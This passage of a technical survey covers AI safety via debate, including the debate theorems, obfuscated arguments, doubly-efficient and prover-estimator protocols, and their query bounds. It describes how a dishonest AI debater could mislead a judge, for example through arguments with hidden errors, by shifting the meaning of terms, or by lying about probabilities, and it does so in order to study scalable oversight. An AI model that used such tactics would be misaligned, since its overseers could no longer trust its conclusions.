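| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

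In the version without a fixed digit, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Much of the gain came from making the liar choose a digit in advance. If the liar has to argue that a 5 is a 6, the honest side can pick pixels that distinguish the two and ignore the other eight digits. Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest side could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

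The result shows that honesty had an advantage when both sides played nearly as well as possible and neither could fake evidence. It does not show whether training would produce such play or whether a human judge would do as well. In 2026, Guan and colleagues reused this kind of judge as the oracle in a test of a single-prover protocol.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The theorem guarantees a correct verdict only if the debater arguing for the true side plays well. Chen and colleagues therefore object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Guan and colleagues add that the verifier then has a powerful model helping it, although oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

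Irving and colleagues expect the reward to make both models honest, even if neither is honest by nature, because Bob can win by exposing Alice whenever she lies. This works only if a lie is easier to refute than to sustain, which they call their central claim. They say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a particular setting.

An honest debater may have an advantage because a lie has to be consistent with everything around it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photo of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the photo shows a cat, and Alice says a small rectangle is centred on its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie,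 and the dispute narrows until Alice can settle it by revealing her one pixel. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they didn't run a formal experiment.

They also point out that in real training, unlike in these games, nobody assigns a model to the false side, so both models can give the same true answer. A model can also argue that the question is too hard to settle, and the judge should reward it if the argument succeeds. Self-play keeps the opponents at a similar level, so each faces a harder task as the other improves.

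Equal ability matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same network for both sides largely solves this, but speaking first or second can still be an advantage. In the digit experiment with six pixels, the honest side won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. To address this, designers could have both sides speak at the same time, or debate each question twice with the roles swapped.

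Irving and colleagues are less sure about the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Bob may be unable to correct a false belief if his refutation rests on premises that the judge rejects. Many judgments also combine a lot of weak evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues doubt that this works when the parts combine in complicated ways. Random events are also a problem, because Alice could describe a simulation in which every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, and no single step would reveal the deception.

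Training could also fail to reach honest play. Once both models are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, so a model that starts lying again would win for a while. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman model to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both models for honesty instead, but without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a lie.

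### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

An OpenAI team began testing such questions with people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's aim as conveying correct answers from experts to people who lack their expertise. A 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, reports on debates about physics problems, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so they had to rely on the debaters.

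Dishonest debaters first succeeded by being evasive or using ambiguous words, so the team tightened the rules. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. If Bob suspects Alice will change the meaning of a term later, he can question a copy of her saved at the moment she used it, which doesn't know how the debate continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered for them. With debaters of unlimited computing power, this rule extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of claims whose proofs can be exponentially long. But none of the rules stopped what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

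*Debate update* illustrates the idea with the factors of a large number, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example to many intervals. Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes that neither debater can find. Both debaters can still use a fast test to learn that N is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the range where a factor could lie into 1,000 intervals that seem equally likely to contain one, and asserts of each that it contains no factor of N. Her reasoning is valid, because N would be prime if all 1,000 assertions were true, and at least 998 of them are true.

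Bob knows that at least one assertion is false, but he would have to locate a factor to say which one. If he guesses, his chance of picking a false one is at most 0.2%. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she needed no more ability than Bob to build the argument. The problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor N and point to the right interval.

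Alice doesn't need cryptography for this. To defend any false claim F, she can pick a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, then assert that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it can't imply the false claim F, and if A is false, the first assertion is wrong. She can split each assertion in the same way with a new statement that is 50% likely. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can only say that each is 99.9% likely to be true. In the physics debates, people did something similar in ordinary language, choosing sub-claims that an honest expert might make and that had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong.

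### Why the judge can't draw a conclusion from Bob's failure

Bob's failure to find an error is evidence for Alice's claim only if he would probably have found an error had there been one, so it isn't always a good reason to let Alice win. In the factoring example, suppose Bob picks one interval at random and the judge somehow learns whether it contains a factor. The judge would find no error 100% of the time if Alice's argument were sound, and at least 99.8% of the time if it were false. Finding no error therefore raises the odds in Alice's favour by a factor of at most about 1.002.

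The opposite rule also fails. If Bob could win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat every long, correct argument the same way. Whichever debater was honest, the judge would hear one call the argument reliable and the other say that it probably contains an error.

An honest debater might counter an obfuscated argument by explaining why it is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano think this could work for factoring, because the debater can tell the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. It is more difficult in physics, where an expert may distrust an approach because of experience with many similar problems and have no step-by-step reason to offer a layperson. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two that were less than half written out had about 30 claims each, and judges would often have needed to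 be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano found they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They did not report how often judges accepted these arguments, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. There is therefore good evidence that people can build such arguments, but only weak evidence of how often the arguments would win. Even so, debaters arrived at the tactic without any cryptography, which is a bad sign for training because training would reward a model for discovering it.

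The obfuscated arguments problem greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA, the class with proofs short enough for a randomised verifier to check in polynomial time. In practice, either the debaters would have to search the whole argument for errors, or the conclusion would have to be wrong only if many steps are wrong, so that random checks find one. In the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, polynomial-time debaters write out the full argument, while the prover-estimator protocol of 2025 and 2026 relies on arguments that tolerate small errors in their sub-claims.

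## Counting the judge's queries in debate, 2023–2026

The 2018 debate theorem establishes which problems a judge can settle, but not how many human judgments that takes, and its honest debater may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed both problems in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In the simplest version, the judge can check a computation of any length by asking the expert one question, and the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires.

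Three quantities describe a debate protocol: the running time P of each honest debater, the running time V of the judge, and the number q of oracle queries the judge makes. Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. If the answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least c. If it is no, an honest Bob must keep her probability of winning at or below s. Both conditions must hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing time, with c > 1/2 > s. A debate is doubly efficient if P is polynomial, V grows at most linearly with the length of the input and of each oracle question, and q grows more slowly than the input, or ideally not at all.

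This definition weakens Chen and colleagues' objection that debate needs two equally capable models. One of the models must still argue honestly, but it can be much weaker than its opponent as long as it can carry out the computation and predict the oracle's answers.

### Settling a dispute with one question

The debaters and the judge all know a procedure M of T steps, some of which ask the oracle a question. M can be a computer program or a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as a plan for a meta-analysis. The protocol has three moves:

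1. Alice writes down the result of every step of M.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge reads only those results and redoes the step, asking the oracle if the step calls for it. Alice wins if her result for that step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose M checks whether at least three of five studies on caffeine are free of clear methodological flaws. M queries an expert about each study in steps 1 to 5, adds up the yes answers in steps 6 to 9, and compares the total with three in step 10. Only two studies are free of such flaws, but Alice argues that the answer is yes and misreports the expert's verdict on study 4.

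| Step | Instruction | Correct result | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is study 1 free of clear flaws? | yes | yes |
| 2 | Is study 2 free of clear flaws? | no | no |
| 3 | Is study 3 free of clear flaws? | yes | yes |
| 4 | Is study 4 free of clear flaws? | no | yes |
| 5 | Is study 5 free of clear flaws? | no | no |
| 6 | Count the yes answers in steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Add the answer from step 3 | 2 | 2 |
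| 8 | Add the answer from step 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Add the answer from step 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | Is the total at least 3? | no | yes |

Alice's results differ from the correct ones in steps 4, 8, 9 and 10, but Bob has to choose step 4. He would lose by naming step 8, because it follows correctly from what Alice wrote earlier (2 + 1 = 3). If he names step 4, the judge asks the expert about study 4, learns that it has a clear flaw, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had reported all five verdicts correctly but made a mistake in the addition, the judge would not have needed the expert.

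If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the ones before it, because otherwise the last step would be the true output of M. Bob finds such a step by running M himself and looking for the first step where Alice's result differs from his. If the true answer is yes, Alice writes down the true results, and every step Bob could name passes the check. The honest debater always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0.

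Each debater runs M once, which takes O(T log T) time, where O means "at most a fixed multiple of". The factor log T covers keeping track of the position in the computation. The judge makes at most one query and needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of an oracle question. For the parity of 1,000 answers, the judge always reaches the right verdict with one query, whereas with a single prover it needs at least 667 queries for a soundness error of 1/3.

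That comparison assumes an honest debater who knows every oracle answer. If Bob predicts the expert's verdicts correctly only 99% of the time, and Alice lies about one verdict in 1,000, he will disagree with her on about eleven steps and be wrong on ten of them. If he can't tell which disagreement is over the lie, he picks it only about 9% of the time. An honest Alice with the same accuracy has a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000) of getting all 1,000 verdicts right, and a well-informed Bob needs only one mistake to win. Poor predictions can let false claims through in debate, unlike with a single prover.

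After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate for each new task, but without human raters. The user trusts Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw, so Bob's reliability matters as much in everyday use as in training.

### Questioning separate copies of a debater

The judge in this protocol reads a few entries of a transcript that may have millions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the halving method of 2018 to prove a theorem for a judge who reads the whole debate. The honest debaters still need O(T log T) time and the judge still makes at most one query. But the judge has to read the memory contents that Alice states at each halving, so the judge's time rises to O(S log T), where S is the size of the memory. For a million steps and a memory of 10,000 bits, the judge has to check about 200,000 bits over twenty halvings.

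Reading selectively is one part of cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues had introduced the other part, questioning copies of a debater, to stop people from shifting the meaning of their words. One of their physics debates concerned a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and in that case the water need not spill over. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

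Under cross-examination, the honest debater asks several copies of the opponent, all saved before the attack, which meaning they intended. If the copies agree, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If they disagree, it shows the judge the contradiction. The same method works when a computation's memory is too large for the judge to read. Copies that haven't been told which step is in dispute must answer consistently about single bits of the memory, or the opponent can expose them.

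The 2023 definition lets the debaters and the judge question copies of either debater that can't communicate with one another. A developer can easily do this with a language model by running a second copy or removing the earlier messages from the model's context.

### An expert who answers with probabilities

To allow for disagreement among experts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes to a question z with some probability, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen expert. An error in one of these probabilities may be too small for anyone to detect, but thousands of such errors can add up. They therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz at the true oracle O, which means that for every other oracle O′,

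|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

If each oracle probability changes by at most a small amount, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than K times that amount.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition by comparing an average with a parity. Suppose every expert answers no to each of 1,000 questions, and an error raises each probability of yes from 0 to 0.1%. If M outputs the answer to one question picked at random, its probability of outputting yes also rises to 0.1%, and K is about 1. If M instead outputs yes when the number of yes answers is odd, that probability rises from 0 to 43%, and K is about 1,000. They argue that asking for such a parity is almost meaningless, because its true value depends on differences that no survey could measure.

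The debate now goes through M one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that this step gives a yes.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure.

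If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins when the last step gives a yes. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that 75% of experts would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, their sum is 1.47, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.47. Since 0.47 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if the expert had found a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

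The copies keep the random numbers fair. If either debater picks a number honestly, and the other number can't depend on it, the result is uniformly random, so Alice no longer picks what happens, though she still states the probabilities. This resolves the difficulty with random events that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018.

The proof treats the debate as a run of M with a slightly wrong oracle. An honest Bob stops any step where Alice's probability is clearly off, so the probabilities he lets pass are almost certainly within 1/(150K) of the true ones. By the Lipschitz condition, these errors together change M's output probability by less than 1/150. If Alice's claim is false, M with the correct oracle outputs yes with probability at most 1/3. Her chance of winning is therefore at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 0.06 = 2/5, where the 0.06 allows for unlucky samples. If her claim is true, she wins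 with probability at least 3/5. The judge can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

The judge makes O(K²) queries, so if K is constant, the number does not grow with the length of the computation. But the judge has to ask the disputed question 192 · (150K)² · ln 100 times, which is about 20 million for K = 1, because the protocol requires measuring a percentage to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even with a sharper statistical estimate, the judge would need about 2 million answers. Running M once with real experts takes at most T answers, so with the published constants, the debate saves human effort only if M asks more than 20 million questions.

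The query count rises with K, and for long computations it falls below T only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Even a majority vote can fail this condition. With 1,001 questions on which experts split almost evenly, K is about 25, and it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. If 90% of experts agree on every question, K is only a little above 2, so the theorem is most useful for decisions that are not close.

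DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* uses the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is correct, with slightly different constants, and counts each participant's queries.

### When the model proposes the solution itself

The protocols so far assume that the debaters already have a procedure, M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend both protocols to tasks where the model has to find a solution, which they call a witness. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning and tell the model to devise a plan, justify each step and carry it out. Alice first writes down the witness, which here is the plan and its justification. M then becomes "check that every step of the plan is clearly justified, then execute the plan", and the debate proceeds as before. If the claim is false, no witness can pass M, so Bob can always find an error.

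The table lists the resources each version uses. The last column gives Alice's chance of winning when she is honest and right, and her chance when she is wrong and Bob is honest.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries | Alice wins if right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | 1 / 0 |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | 1 / 0 |
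| Answers with probabilities | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | at least 3/5 / at most 2/5 |
| Witness, fixed answers | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | 1 / 0 |
| Witness, answers with probabilities | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | at least 3/5 / at most 2/5 |

The running times for the witness versions exclude the time the honest debater spends finding the witness, and finding one can be far harder than checking it. This matters most for claims that something does not exist. If Alice falsely claims that a company broke no law, Bob can refute her by naming one incriminating page, and the expert reads only that page. But if Bob overlooks the page, Alice wins.

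### Arguments too long to write out

These theorems cover tasks for which someone could write out a complete argument and a patient person could check each step. On these tasks, obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate, do not help a liar. If Alice wants to show that a 300-digit number is prime by arguing that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor, she has to write out the steps that establish this for each interval, not just assert it. By trial division, that would take up to 10^150 steps.

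The same requirement rules out many true claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned a quick and reliable rule of thumb from its training data, where a justification that people could judge might be as long as the whole dataset. A justification can still be far too long even if people can follow anything a model does with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps, as one might expect if human judgment is itself a kind of computation. If a model needs a million steps and the version for people needs the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion steps.

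One remedy is for Alice to expand only the step that Bob disputes, but this allows obfuscated arguments again, because Bob may not know which step to pick. The only safe alternative is to expand every step. Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Expanding all of them would take a million steps, while writing the short version and expanding one step would take 2,000 in total.

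*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor. If the copy wrongly answers no, Bob can prove the error because he knows the factors. This works only if he can make up problems with known answers that look just like the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, he can't feasibly produce even one solved example. The copy could also answer "I don't know", and in 2024 nobody knew exactly when that answer should count against Alice's original argument.

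### Counting every bit the judge reads

The 2023 theorems count the judge's questions to the expert. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) also counts how much of the debate the judge reads. For a function f that gives a yes or no for every n-bit input, the debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read in the worst case to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones, and there is no limit on how much the debaters write.

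If a circuit of s gates with two inputs each computes f, the debate query complexity is at most log₂(s) + 3. The proof uses the one-step protocol again. Alice, arguing for yes, writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or the output gate if Alice's value for it is no. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a million gates, the number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in total. For a billion gates, the judge reads 33.

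For shallow circuits, the bound improves slightly to the circuit's depth plus 1, where depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The debaters work backwards from the output, and at each gate one of them points to whichever of the gate's inputs supports their case. For a contract of 1,000 clauses, ten levels of AND gates are enough to check that every clause is good. If one is bad, Bob uses ten bits to point to it, and the judge reads those bits and the verdict on that clause, 11 bits in total.

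The judge cannot do much better. The first bit the judge reads is always the same, the second is one of at most two depending on the first answer, the third is one of at most four, and so on. A judge who reads b bits can therefore reach at most 2^b − 1 different bits over all possible debates. If f depends on all n input bits, each must be among them, because changing a bit the judge never reads cannot change the verdict. The judge therefore needs at least log(n) bits, or at least 10 for the 1,000 clauses and at least 20 for an input of a million bits.

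Letting the judge make random choices hardly reduces the number of bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a judge, even if allowed to err with probability up to 1/3, still needs at least log(n) − 3 bits. For each position in the input, they take two inputs that differ only at that position and require opposite verdicts. They then construct a debate that could take place on either input by having each debater play honestly for the input on which that debater is right. The judge can distinguish the two cases only by reading the bit at that position, and a judge who reads fewer than log(n) − 3 bits misses it for at least seven eighths of the positions.

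An older theorem seems to contradict this, but it does not count the input bits that the judge reads, while the 2026 measure does. As Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in 1995 that for every problem in PSPACE, a judge who makes random choices and can read the whole input needs only a constant number of bits of the debate. Their proof also builds on probabilistically checkable proofs, so it does not apply to computations that query a black-box expert.

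### Logarithmic reading and PSPACE

In their main theorem of 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory if it also receives a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

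Every such problem needs only O(log n) bits because Alice and Bob can hold a second debate about the judge's procedure. In the first debate, which the 2018 theorem provides, the judge reads the entire exchange and applies a polynomial-time procedure that can be written as a circuit. In the second, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, Bob names one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. If the circuit has m gates, the new judge reads log(m) + 3 bits, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n.

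For the converse, suppose the judge reads a·log(n) bits for some constant a. Over all possible debates, this judge could read fewer than n^a different places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read, because each can imagine a move by the opponent and continue from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The judge's rules for what to read next fit in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint. By the 2018 theorem, debates of this kind solve only problems in PSPACE/poly.

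*Debate is efficient with your time* says that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem, but that figure is too low for hard problems. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, where n is the input length, the new judge reads 43 bits. With n³ gates, it reads 63. Both numbers are still small for problems that might take longer than the age of the universe to solve directly.

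Nobody knows whether any efficiently solvable problem needs noticeably more than log(n) bits, and there is a reason why this is hard to settle. Suppose someone proved that a problem in P has a debate query complexity of at least log(n) + 6. Since the complexity is at most log(s) + 3 for any circuit of size s that solves the problem,

log(n) + 6 ≤ log(s) + 3, and therefore s ≥ 8n.

To show that a judge needs 26 bits for some million-bit problem in P, a mathematician would have to prove that every circuit for the problem needs at least about 8 million gates, or eight per input bit. The best bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, from 2002, is about five gates per input bit, or 5 million for a problem of this size. Complexity theorists believe that some problems in P need far larger circuits, but proving it for a specific problem is notoriously difficult. This makes it hard to rule out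 that 25 bits are enough for every million-bit problem in P, but it is not evidence that they are.

### What the bit count leaves out

Debate query complexity does not limit the debaters' computing time. This matters little in the circuit protocol, where an honest debater only has to evaluate the circuit. But for a general problem in PSPACE, the honest debater may need exponential time, and if real debaters have less, obfuscated arguments become possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the logarithmic bound holds for debaters with limited computing power.

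The measure also counts all bits equally, however long they take to obtain. In the contract example, ten of the judge's 11 bits only say which clause to look at, and a clerk could read them in a second. The last bit is the lawyer's verdict on that clause, which might take an hour. Going from 11 bits to 23 could leave the lawyer's time unchanged, while a second verdict would double it. The 2023 count of oracle queries is therefore more informative for estimating how much time a check takes, and Li and colleagues returned to counting queries to human judgment in October 2026.

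The step from PSPACE/poly to O(log n) bits requires a written circuit for the judge's procedure, so that Alice can fill in its gates. Neither a person nor a large language model acting as judge has a procedure that the debaters could write out. The 2026 theorems also contain no human-judgment oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave both cases open, as well as whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

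## Debate that requires arguments to tolerate errors, 2025–2026

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only because Alice writes out every step, which she can't do for many true claims. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the debaters again expand only a small part of the argument. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be wrong and no longer has to point to the error. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees for the same kind of argument. In both protocols, Alice can count on winning with a true claim only if her argument would survive a few mistakes.

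An argument here is a decomposition tree. Alice splits a claim into q sub-claims, splits one of those again, and after h levels reaches a claim that an expert can answer directly. A fixed rule called the aggregator, such as "true if most of these papers support it" or "true if all of these are true", turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. If every claim is split into 99 sub-claims for three levels, the full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions for the expert.

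### Betting against the opponent's probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob goes through the sub-claims and states the probability that each is true. After each one, a trusted random draw with that probability marks the sub-claim true or false, and Bob can take the earlier marks into account.
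4. The aggregator combines the marks into a verdict. Alice wins points from Bob if the verdict differs from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. After h levels, the expert answers the last claim, and that answer takes the place of the verdict.

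The number of points is the gap between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. Alice also receives a small initial reward if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

The obfuscated argument from 2020 has 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then gives the first assertion a 1/1,024 chance of being false. If the draw marks it true, he gives the second a 1/1,023 chance, and so on. The draws always mark exactly one assertion false, so the verdict matches the probability he gave the conclusion. Overall, he gives each assertion about a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 1/1,024 of the stake in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and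 loses 1,023/1,024 of it in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero.

Bob can also lie, but the growing stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose the stakes quadruple from 1/256 for the opening payment to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1 for the expert's answer. Alice correctly says the claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 60%, which lowers her average opening payment by 0.4/256, or about 0.0016. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the sub-claims, the verdict comes out true and he loses 0.4/64 = 0.00625. To avoid that loss, he has to lie about the sub-claims too. If at least one of those probabilities must then be off by 0.1, Alice picks that sub-claim, and Bob loses 0.1/16, also 0.00625, if he returns to the truth. He can postpone the loss until the expert answers, but he can't reduce it.

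This works only if Bob can't create a large error in the conclusion by making tiny errors in many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρδ. In the example, ρ is 4, so an error of 0.4 in the conclusion requires an error of at least 0.1 in at least one sub-claim. If the conclusion instead required 99 sub-claims to all be true, Bob could make the same error of 0.4 by shifting the probability of each sub-claim by only 0.004. Alice would then win back at most about 0.00025 at the next stake, less than the 0.0016 she lost because of his lie.

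An honest Alice therefore loses her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that the protocol returns no answer to questions with unstable arguments, which is safe but makes the protocol of little use if such questions are common.

The definition of stability has changed since the protocol first appeared. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) required that if Bob assigns each sub-claim a probability of 90%, he should assign the main claim, say, 95%. Several independent pieces of evidence can meet this requirement because they are seldom all wrong at once. But Bob could also say there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong together, and then the conclusion would also be wrong 10% of the time. The later definition, which uses ρ, covers such linked errors, so ρ is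 never less than 1 for a conclusion that depends on its sub-claims.

### A guarantee on average, with Alice moving first

If Alice answers every question correctly and her arguments are ρ-stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(h+1), or 1/256 in the example. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most 0.9/256 plus a small error term, whether or not her arguments are stable.

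Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this strategy exists by starting with a Bob who gives equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever some test that uses Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, they use the test to correct him. After a limited number of corrections, no such test is left, and Alice can't bet against him at a profit. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists and how large he has to be. The bound on his size contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and more than 10^59 for 99, so the theorem is useful only for claims that split into a few parts.

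Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) chooses the best reply. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims on at least 99% of questions and has stable arguments on at least 99%, she gives a wrong answer to fewer than 5% of questions in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. This bound is an average over questions, so she could still be wrong every time on some rare type of question. The judge also learns little from a single debate about who is right, because the payoffs only correlate with the truth.

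Bob also needs to know what Alice knows. Irving wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that a stronger or very different Alice could navigate arguments in ways that Bob can't defend against.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol. They gave two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters questions about long passages, and used a larger language model in place of the expert. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and Alice hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

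Guan and Hou attribute the training failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, not to the size of the models, and they don't regard their result as a refutation of the theory. Their experiment can't clearly separate the two explanations, because the models were small, the trees were shallow, and the stand-in expert gave noisy answers. Training failed before they could test obfuscated arguments, so the result suggests that the protocol is hard to train but provides little evidence about whether it would work once trained.

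### Measuring how few errors can overturn a conclusion

Query complexity researchers had already studied ρ under the name fractional block sensitivity. Let f be the aggregator and z₁, …, z_q the answers that Alice gives for her sub-claims. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B, and no others, changes the verdict of f. Each sensitive block gets a weight w_B, and ρ is the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints:

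maximise Σ_B w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the blocks that contain i have a total weight of at most 1.

The weights describe the best way to hide errors. If a liar uses block B with probability δ·w_B, each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most δ, but the verdict is wrong with probability ρδ. This is why ρ here equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on sub-claims instead of blocks:

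minimise Σ_i t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the sub-claims in B have a total weight of at least 1.

These weights describe the best way to search for errors, because they leave no sensitive block with a weight below 1.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the aggregator is a majority vote. Overturning the majority takes at least 17 errors among the 66, which would leave 49 supporting papers. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers and 0 on the others satisfies the constraints of the dual program and gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.88. Spreading weight evenly over all sets of 17 papers from the 66 gives the same total in the original program, so ρ is exactly 66/17. Li and colleagues round this to 4, which is the value for a very large number of papers.

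If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. If the claim requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99. The table's last column gives ρ³, rounded, for a three-level tree in which every split is the same.

| Rule and Alice's answers | Errors needed to change the verdict | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 yes | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 yes | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
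| Majority, 55 of 99 yes | 6 | 9.17 | 770 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 yes | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All must be true, 99 of 99 yes | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

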